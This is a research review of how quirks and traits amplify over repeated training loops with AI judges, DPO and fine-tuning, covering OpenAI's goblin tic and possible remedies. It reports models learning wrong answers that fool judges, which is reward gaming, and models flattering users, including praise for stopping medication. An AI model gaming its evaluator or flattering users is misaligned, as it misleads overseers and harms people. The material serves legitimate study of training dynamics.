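In two of the three training methods, models learned by imitating text from the previous cycle, and only that text passed from one cycle to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, the latest model answered personal questions about work, health or money, and a fresh copy of the initial model was trained on the answers. In document training, the models extended short prefixes into free-form documents, as a rough stand-in for pretraining on web text.

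Amplification was rare under both methods. Document training produced it in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. Fine-tuning produced a few striking cases, but they depended on small details of the setup. A model seeded with 24 examples of faith in luck amplified the trait when each cycle used 30 or 40 new examples, but with 26 seed examples, the trait nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some longer runs it persisted for 20 cycles without growing.

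That pattern fits iterated learning, in which learners rely more on their priors when samples are small. Here, the prior is the initial model's low level of the trait. Samples of 30 are also small enough that a trait could rise or fall a lot by chance.

Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds to repeat the fine-tuning runs in which a trait had amplified. When they kept the same seeded model and redrew only the later sampling and training, the trait amplified again in 43 of 170 runs. Of those 43, 36 were for hopelessness, and the other 7 came from the 110 runs for other traits. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait amplified in only 1 of 170 runs.

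The second figure partly reflects a problem with the seeded model. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised that model from the 5% threshold of trait strength to the 40% threshold. A retrained seed model therefore often lacked the trait, so later cycles had nothing to amplify. The results with documents were less fragile, since some of the successes held up when the batch size and learning rate changed.

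The fine-tuned models that did amplify a trait usually stopped writing coherently. One model with faith in luck reached nearly the maximum trait score by answering mostly in emojis. Models with a hopelessness trait repeated apologies or single words. Flattery was an exception that would be harder to notice, because the answers stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

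### The same traits under preference training

The third method was DPO, which Roe and colleagues ran on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The first cycle used 100 seed examples as chosen answers and the initial model's answers as rejected ones. In every later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model, while the rejected ones still came from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model, which also became the new reference model.

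Faith in luck now grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle, at all five values of $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4, and in some runs it reached an extreme level and stayed there. Bliss also grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately and misalignment very little. Trait scores in the early cycles were close to the initial model's, so a leaning too weak for the scoring to detect was enough to start the growth.

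This is the more worrying result because coherence scores mostly stayed high while the model degraded in other ways, such as a collapse in average sentence length. In three runs with many pairs and a weak penalty, coherence dropped sharply and the model's word choices became much less varied.

When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth nearly disappeared. In the only exception, which used a constant learning rate and a large set of new pairs, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

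Continuing from the latest model is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues also ran document training without restarts, and no trait amplified noticeably. The contrast between new and old answers evidently matters too, because it pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved.

The equations show how the two ingredients combine. If chosen answers come from the latest policy and rejected ones from the initial model, the reward that best explains the choices is

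$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{latest}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{initial}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the trait follows a bell curve with an average of 0 in the initial model and $z$ in the latest one. This reward rises with the trait at a slope of $z/\sigma^2$, and a full round of training moves the average by $z/\beta$. The round therefore multiplies the trait's average by $1 + 1/\beta$ if it started from the latest model, or by $1/\beta$ if it started from the initial model.

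Both factors exceed 1 for every $\beta$ that Roe and colleagues tried, so if training had reached the optimum, the trait should have grown every cycle whether training continued or restarted. But most runs made one pass over at most 160 pairs, so they must have stopped far short of the optimum. If training instead moves the average by $kz$ per cycle, the factors become $1 + k$ and $k$. With $k = 0.5$, five cycles make the trait 7.6 times as strong when training continues, but shrink it to about 3% of its original strength when training restarts.

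On this account, restarting protects a model only while each round of training is gentle. The exception, which used a constant learning rate and more data, is consistent with this, although with $k$ above 1 the trait should have kept growing past the second cycle. A restart may be less effective for developers who train for much longer in each round.

This loop uses a fixed rule instead of a judge whose taste could evolve. The rule always prefers the latest model's answers to the initial model's, and the effective preference for the trait strengthens only because "latest" refers to a different model each time. Roe and colleagues intended this as a simplified picture of users who consistently like the newest model best. In the notation of the runaway model, they fixed $\eta$, so their results can't show whether a model that writes more of something also comes to like it more.

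The experiments were also small. They used only the Qwen and Llama families, single-turn prompts and at most about a thousand examples per cycle. All the DPO runs described here used one 4-billion-parameter model. Twelve questions capture only some of the ways a trait can appear. Roe and colleagues think their open-ended prompts made amplification more likely because they left the models room to express the traits.

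The 15-point rule has the opposite effect, because it can miss slow growth. A trait that gained two points per cycle would be up only 12 points after six cycles and would count as stable. The finding that imitation rarely amplifies traits therefore applies only to large, fast changes, and a loop gain of 1.05 could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Comparison with the four predicted cases

The experiments cover the four kinds of loop unevenly.

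| Experiment | Reference model | Source of preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Replaced | The latest model's grades | Length rose 42%, then 64% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, with length rule | Replaced | The latest model's grades | Length stayed near 2,000 characters |
| Roe and colleagues, continuing | Replaced | Fixed rule favoring the latest model | Reliable growth in some traits |
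| Roe and colleagues, restarting | Fixed | Fixed rule favoring the latest model | Growth nearly absent |

The prediction about the anchor holds up well. Roe and colleagues' two DPO versions differed in almost nothing but the anchor, yet their outcomes were completely different. Formatting also kept increasing in Zhang and colleagues' online DPO runs, which used a frozen judge and a replaced reference model.

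The prediction about the judge is untested, because none of the studies in the table ran the same loop with both a frozen and an inherited judge and compared a quirk between the two. The nearly flat lengths in the second row aren't evidence against the prediction, because the length rule directly disadvantaged long answers.

### Experiments that follow the judge as well

Some work from 2026 comes closer to separating changes in the judge from changes in the policy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts about grade-school math problems. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for the judge to approve. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy didn't improve.

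The growth didn't require any change in the judge, because the policy had found errors that looked right to several judges. Zhou kept the original model as the judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after a round of training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. A Gemma judge also accepted more of the later answers (92%, up from 76%), as did a Llama judge (57%, up from 48%). The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average, so the increase wasn't due to longer answers.

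The effect was less consistent in a Gemma model trained on its own verdicts, appearing in three of five runs. Any single self-rewarding run, including Yuan and colleagues', therefore calls for similar caution.

An experiment on runaway growth would need to track the same quirk in both the answers and the judge over several rounds. Rescoring the answers with a fixed judge isolates the change in the answers, and giving successive judges the same answers isolates the change in the judge.

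*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) further trains three models in each of ten rounds. One writes difficult tasks, a second answers them, and a separate reward model judges the answers. To avoid reinforcing the judge's biases, the method doesn't train the judge on its own scores. Instead, the judge learns to prefer the second model's answers to the task-writer's, because only the second model has been trained to answer well. It also learns to prefer an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks over one written in a single attempt.

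With this arrangement, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through the tenth round. With a frozen judge, it improved at about the same pace for three rounds and then leveled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Because a judge that changes with the policy can be useful, developers have a reason to build such loops despite the risk.

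The labels could still contain a quirk. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check them, it preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, though this rose above 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. An answer assembled from several parts is probably longer than one written in a single attempt, so the judge might learn to reward length even when the longer answer is worse. The retrained judge did improve on RM-Bench, a public test of whether judges detect subtle errors and resist differences in style, which is mild evidence that it didn't increasingly favor style. But a better overall score doesn't show how much the judge's weight on length changed from round to round.

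*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats as an open question whether training a judge inside its own loop escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, cites earlier reports that political bias and models' preference for their own outputs grew over repeated rounds. According to Roe and colleagues, the political bias result came from GPT-2 models imitating their own articles, so no judge was involved. The result on models' preference for their own outputs is more relevant, but it may only reflect the preference for predictable text that Wataoka and colleagues found.

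Hahm and colleagues found the same bias in a reward model and in the policy trained on it. But none of the 2026 experiments described here follows one quirk through both the judge and the policy over several rounds, and such an experiment may not exist yet. A good first test would be to give each of J-Zero's ten successive judges the same pairs of long and short answers, and to record the length of the policy's answers in every round. This would show whether the judges' preference for long answers and the length of the policy's answers grew together.

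## Quirks that grew across generations of deployed models

The best-documented quirk to grow from one released model to the next is the mention of goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It grew by accident in a product already in use, so OpenAI had to work out the cause afterward.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors and asked the team to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

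A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. This time, OpenAI noticed that the mentions were especially common in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

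OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. In the exact solution for preference training, each prompt is separate, so a reward for Nerdy answers should leave all other answers unchanged. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in others. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes another side effect of training a personality. When researchers trained five models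 to sound warmer, the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

The habit could also spread through fine-tuning data. OpenAI explains that answers a model generates during reinforcement learning can become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

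OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. Retiring Nerdy would by itself have removed about two-thirds of the goblin mentions if the responses that had used it then mentioned goblins as rarely as all the others. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and other creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, as a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, to avoid them unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and received something closer to a goblin.

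Simple questions could miss the habit. A LessWrong post, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, describes a test by someone who had not seen OpenAI's explanation. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. When asked an open-ended question about fantasy and adventure, the five models tested mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers. The tester took this as evidence that training was not the cause, but OpenAI attributes the habit to training. A commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor saw goblins in every other turn of one conversation. If the quirk depends that much on tone, a test has to use the kinds of requests that bring it out.

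### What kind of loop it was

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, and the tic becomes more common in the model's answers. Fine-tuning on those answers then makes it more common still. This feedback runs between the model's outputs and its training data. A runaway also requires the preference for a trait to strengthen because the trait has grown, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the reward favored goblins more in later models than in earlier ones. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a language model, a trained reward model or a simpler program, so we can't tell whether the judge could have inherited anything from earlier models.

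A frozen judge could explain the growth. A 175% rise multiplies a word's rate by 2.75, and if the word is rare, its odds rise by nearly the same factor. One round of training changed the odds by about that much in the bullet-point example, so a preference for goblins as slight as that judge's preference for bullet points could have produced the rise after GPT-5.1. The same preference could have produced another rise if the next model started from its predecessor's habits. OpenAI hasn't published the strength of its penalty or how close training came to the optimum, so this comparison shows only that the preference didn't have to be strong or growing.

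Answers with goblins may have scored well only because they were playful. They were probably more playful than answers without goblins, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Goblins would then be like the closing summaries in the earlier example, which came with better answers. Scoring matched pairs of answers, identical except for a neutral word in place of "goblin" in one of them, would show whether the reward favored goblins themselves.

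Asking the model for its opinion of goblins would not reveal the quirk. In the LessWrong test, GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" in all ten tries with no system prompt, and "good" in all ten with the Codex instructions that discouraged it from mentioning goblins.

The increase in GPT-5.5 is the hardest part to explain. Recycled answers are one possible cause, but Roe and colleagues found that imitation alone seldom strengthens a trait. If OpenAI chose the highest-scoring answers for fine-tuning, the old reward would have influenced training again through that selection, as in Ferbach and colleagues' model. The reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, since training began before OpenAI found the problem, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

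Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that OpenAI gave no absolute rates and didn't separate the effects of the Nerdy instructions, the reward and the recycled data. Users may also have picked up the model's vocabulary and fed it back in their own messages. Without absolute rates, a 175% rise could mean that goblins went from appearing in 4 answers per million to 11 per million, or from 4 per thousand to 11 per thousand.

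Even so, the repeated increases, the reward and the contaminated fine-tuning data together make a good case for amplification across generations, but they don't establish runaway growth.

### Later models and other developers

OpenAI apparently hasn't published a goblin count for any model after GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to October 1, 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. An OpenAI note from September 2026 uses side-by-side examples to show improvements in stock terminology and awkward phrasing but gives no general rate for verbal tics. The complaints about Astra in the review concern dense wording and repeated explanations, not creatures, which is weak evidence that the repairs worked.

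The review doesn't document any case at another developer in which one model version passed a verbal habit to the next. The closest is a discussion on V2EX, a Chinese forum, where users complained about coined expressions and convoluted sentences in the output of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Some blamed distillation (training on another model's outputs), which would be a form of inheritance, but Wu and colleagues consider this explanation speculative.

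Anthropic has published flattery scores for two versions of Claude Opus. In about 4,000 automated investigations of each model, scored from 1 to 10 (lower is better), the average fell slightly, from 1.77 for Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5.

A habit can also become more common in newer models without being inherited. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject, as saying models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". If developers give newer models harder tasks, the models might get stuck more often, and so swear more, even if they are no more likely than older models to swear when stuck.

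To track a habit from one version to the next, researchers need to give each version the same tasks and know exactly which model they are testing. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch with a version that repeated itself less, but kept the same name. A count of repetitions over that week would have combined results from two models. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the exact time of every test. They also propose measuring both the share of responses that contain a habit and the share in which it is out of place. The second measure matters because researchers using only a simple count would have mistaken OpenAI's frogs for a tic.

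### When people supply the preferences

People's preferences can produce the same kinds of quirks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that many found the model unusable. The company withdrew it after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The company's standard evaluations had missed the problem before release.

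Experiments also suggest that people reward flattery. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. Training on those ratings would make a model more flattering even without an AI judge.

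The evidence on overused words is less clear. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become unusually common in biomedical abstracts since 2020. The words were much rarer in the likely training sources they checked, such as Wikipedia and news text. The words also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against the theory that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English. Tests on Llama models suggested that fine-tuning or human feedback played a part, but an experiment with human readers was inconclusive.

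A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), tested the role of human feedback more directly by having the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue thousands of half-finished abstracts. Only the Instruct version had preference training. The last column of the table shows the Bradley–Terry bonus that would produce each increase in one round of training to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$.

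| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "secondly" | 6.1 | 103.4 | 0.28 |
| "underscore" | 4.3 | 124.9 | 0.34 |
| "firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 | 0.39 |
| "nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 | 0.44 |

Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts that Llama Instruct had written from the same notes. The abstracts in each pair were about equally long, but one had many of the words that Instruct used more than Base, and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless responses, 4,039 choices remained, 52.4% of them for the abstract with more of those words.

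That preference is almost the same as the bullet-point judge's 52.5% and corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1 for all the favored words in an abstract combined. This is too small to explain the whole increase in the table, which would require a bonus about three to four times as large for each word. Real raters may have stronger preferences than these participants, many of whom failed attention checks. The effect could also have added up over several rounds of training with a replaced anchor. Instruct also differs from Base in other ways, including instruction tuning and safety training, although Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that those cause word overuse.

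A pet word or a flattering tone is therefore poor evidence that an AI judge caused it. Investigators would need to find out who or what supplied the preferences, then check whether that source favors the quirk. OpenAI did the second step for the goblin quirk.

Human preferences can also change in response to a model's habits. In Juzek and Ward's 2024 experiment, readers seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, plausibly because they had come to associate the word with ChatGPT. In the training-loop equations, $\eta$ is negative when the preference for a trait weakens as the trait spreads, which slows the trait's growth.

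But people can also grow attached to what they are used to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* recounts that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it didn't behave like GPT-4o. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a new version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. No one measured how far these users' tastes had changed, but GPT-4o's behavior seems to have shaped what they wanted from its successor.

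## What weakens or breaks the loop

In the runaway model, a quirk grows faster when the judge gives it more weight, when the next judge inherits more of that preference, and when the pull back toward the policy's starting point is weaker. Developers can influence all three. Researchers have tested most of the remedies on judges alone or over a single round of training, so their effect over many generations is still calculated rather than measured.

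### Reducing the judge's weight on the quirk

Weakening a preference helps more if the developer does it in every generation rather than once. With a replaced anchor and an inherited judge, the average length in the earlier example rose by 3.3 standard deviations in ten rounds. Halving only the original preference, from 0.2 to 0.1, would halve that rise to 1.7, but the steps would still grow by 25% a round. Halving the total weight of every new judge, including the part it inherited, would also halve $\eta$. This would lower the loop gain from 1.25 to 1.125, and the average would rise by only 0.9 standard deviations.

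One way to weaken a preference is to train the judge on counterexamples. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* used GPT-4o to add losing answers to ordinary preference pairs. Each added answer had a subtle error and a conspicuous quirk, such as an impressive citation. GPT-4o then checked that the original winner was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed this check. Judges that write out their reasoning were trained on the resulting data by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. Reward models learned to score the winner above all the losing answers at once.

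The team measured how often a correct verdict became wrong when a quirk was present. For a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, training with counterexamples lowered this rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without them lowered it only to 20.7%. For a reward model built on the same Qwen model, the rate was 12.2%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 77.0% to 75.5%.

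However, the new reward model was more accurate on pairs with added quirks (80.5%) than on the same pairs without them. The quirk was in the worse answer in most of the tests and in the losing answers in the training examples, so the model may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. If so, the model would penalize the quirk instead of ignoring it, and a policy trained on its scores would avoid citations even where they help. The study didn't train a policy to test this.

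Fein and colleagues' method, mechanistic reward shaping, doesn't require retraining the judge. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them. To find the part that encodes length, Fein and colleagues subtract the average activations for concise correct answers from those for padded ones. After scaling this difference to a length of 1, they have a direction $p$, and they remove it from the activations $h$ of every answer:

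$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The method reduced the correlation between answer length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older DeBERTa model. Average accuracy across five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging and the effect of an option's position. But it couldn't stop reward models from favoring users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as making the models less likely to favor users' correct suggestions.

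In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) also measured the effect on a policy. They used 500 examples to find the neurons in a reward model whose activity best tracked five features, including length and bold text. Whenever the model scored an answer, they replaced the activity of those neurons, less than 2% of the total, with its median value. They then used the scores to choose training pairs for DPO on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows average features of Gemma's answers before and after DPO, with two different reward models.

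| Reward model | Length (characters) | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,323 | 7.80 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 1,511 | 7.85 | 0.49 | 20.1 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 7.85 | 0.24 | 18.6 |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 1,611 | 7.90 | 0.25 | 18.4 |

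With GRM, DPO added 215 characters to answers, and fixing the neurons removed only 27. The fix removed nearly all the extra paragraph breaks but only about a sixth of the extra bold text. With FsfairX, the fix changed almost nothing, perhaps because the tuning procedure had selected far fewer neurons. A plain length penalty had a much larger effect, making answers shorter than before DPO. The penalty also lowered Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 57.2% to 50.0%. But GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and after an adjustment for length, the penalized policy did better than either of the other GRM versions.

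Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, change the training formula instead of the judge. In the notation used earlier, where $s$ is the policy's own score for an answer, they minimize the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with the quirk and 0 for one without it, and $\theta$ is the labelers' bias, which training estimates along with the policy. If the labelers pick answers with the quirk too often, $\theta$ can account for this, so the policy doesn't need to favor the quirk.

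In a test with simulated labelers who preferred answers signed with a woman's name, ordinary DPO raised the share of such signatures from about 50% to 96%. The new formula kept it at 55% or less. With real labelers, who tended to choose longer answers, DPO lengthened a small Qwen model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the new formula removed about half of that increase.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that labels alone aren't enough to identify a bias that every labeler shares. If all labelers favor bullets equally, their choices look the same as if bullets really made answers better, so someone has to decide how common bullets should be. By default, the method keeps the reference model's rate. That is a poor choice in a loop that replaces its anchor, because it preserves any increase from earlier rounds. A developer could instead set the target to the original model's rate.

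### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Suppressing one quirk can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

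Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula shows how this can happen. For small changes, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length changes the average of any other feature $g$ by about

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, \text{length})$$

Hedging takes words, so confident answers tend to be shorter. If the correlation between confidence and length is −0.5, a penalty that shortens answers by 0.2 standard deviations also raises confidence by 0.1 standard deviations. Reward models already score confident answers higher, which adds to the effect.

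Other experiments show similar shifts. With GRM, Shinoda and colleagues' length penalty raised the number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an existing length correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and 70% used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

A judge can pass a test of the corrected bias and still cause the bias to shift elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or overcorrects, because the outcome also depends on which model the developer trains. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none that reported enough to rule out a shift. When they retested one of these methods, mechanistic reward shaping, it improved the selected answers with four of five reward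 models but made them worse with the fifth.

They recommend optimizing at least two different models against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence and agreement with users in the resulting answers. In a loop, the developer would have to repeat this every round, because the next judge can inherit a new quirk just as it could have inherited the old one.

### Judges from outside the family

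A judge from another developer can have an $\eta$ of zero, because its preferences needn't change when the policy does. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of hidden preferences from judges built on another family's model, which gives some direct support for switching families.

Switching to a judge from another model family also avoids any preference that judges have for answers from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. That average includes the judges' own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study in which judges never scored their own answers, and answers from the same family still had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. A rubric doesn't seem to help. In the medical study, judges favored their own answers by 1.22 places with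 a rubric and 1.26 without one.

*CoEval* (2026) describes a system for ranking models in which no judge scores a model from its own company. Applying this rule to existing rankings changed no model's place and moved scores by at most 0.016. But a bias too small to affect a ranking can still matter in training. In the earlier example, a judge that picked answers with bullets 52.5% of the time doubled the share of answers that used them.

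The main objection is that models from different developers aren't very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across developers.

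In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine AI judges whether other models' answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version).

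Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli's estimates for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

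These studies measured errors on questions with correct answers, but judges also share some stylistic preferences. All five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding, so a panel of them would too.

A mixed panel of judges can prevent most of the acceleration caused by an inherited preference, even if it does nothing about a bias the judges share. Suppose nine judges each start with a weight of 0.2 on length, and only one of them descends from the policy. Averaging their scores leaves the weight at 0.2, but $\eta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.056 because only a ninth of the reward comes from a judge that changes with the policy. With a replaced anchor, the average length after ten rounds is about 1.1, compared with 1.0 under a frozen judge and 3.3 under a single inherited judge.

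This protection weakens if the outside judges learn from the policy's outputs. Developers already train on one another's models, as Shopee did with its judge.

A developer who still wants to train a small judge on a larger teacher model's verdicts can try to clean those verdicts first. Liu and colleagues, who described teacher preference bias, developed AGDe-Judge for this. A second model, the assistant, also labels the training pairs. The method trains a DPO model on the pairs that the teacher and assistant label the same way, and uses that model's scores to discard pairs without a clear winner. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to account for them.

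In the test where GPT-4 had written deliberately bad answers, filtering labels and rewriting explanations with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the assistant raised the small judge's rate of choosing the better answer from 18.2% to 39.1%. The judge still preferred the bad GPT-4 answer in most pairs. Filtering labels alone gave 27.4% and rewriting explanations alone gave 33.5%, further evidence that much of the bias comes from the explanations. With a small Qwen model as the assistant, the full method gave 37.3%, barely above the 36.0% from learning from Qwen alone, though the full method's judge agreed more often with human votes.

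### Strengthening the pull back

Keeping the original reference model is the simplest way to resist a growing quirk, and restarting from the initial model nearly stopped the growth in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs. But the penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits improvements. Doubling the penalty's weight, $\beta$, halves the policy's movement toward better answers as well as toward longer ones.

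New human comparisons act on the judge instead. As a rough approximation, suppose each new judge's weight on a quirk is an average of the weight the judge would inherit and the weight people would give the quirk, with the human part counting in proportion to its share of the labels. If half the labels are human, $\eta$ is halved. This slows the feedback but doesn't guarantee a neutral judge, because the human labelers may prefer the quirk too. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, but such annotators are hard to find when nobody has noticed the quirk.

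Statistical corrections can replace only some of this labeling. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the required human-verified data by more than half. The proof concerns evaluation, but its condition also holds when a policy judges its own answers, because the judge and the model are the same.

Where answers can be right or wrong, a developer can base part of the reward on facts or tests. If test results and the judge each supply half the reward, the judge's weight and $\eta$ are both halved at the same $\beta$, even if the quirk doesn't affect the test results. If the quirk also makes programs fail, the tests add the penalty $c$ from the earlier equations.

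No such test can determine how warm a condolence letter should be, whether advice needs bullet points, or how often a joke should mention goblins, because these are matters of opinion with no correct answer to check against. Here $c$ is zero unless people or a fixed rule penalize the quirk.

Factual checks can still reveal damage from a change in style. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the harm from the length penalty showed up on trivia questions, but accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test didn't change. A developer who used only the multiple-choice test would have missed the harm.

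### How to monitor a loop

To see whether a quirk and the preference for it are growing together, a developer needs to measure both in every generation:

1. Have each new policy answer the same set of prompts, and record how often the quirk appears.
2. Show each new judge the same matched pairs, which differ only in the quirk, with the quirk in the first answer half the time. Convert the judge's preference into log-odds.
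3. Run the first judge on those pairs again. A changed result would point to a problem with the test, such as a different prompt or software version.
4. Measure length, confidence and agreement with users in the policy's answers, in case a correction has moved the pressure elsewhere.

Suppose the first judge picks the answer with the quirk in 55% of pairs and the next judge picks it in 58%. The log-odds rise from $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$ to $\ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$. A policy's step is proportional to the log-odds, so this rise of three percentage points makes the step about 60% larger.

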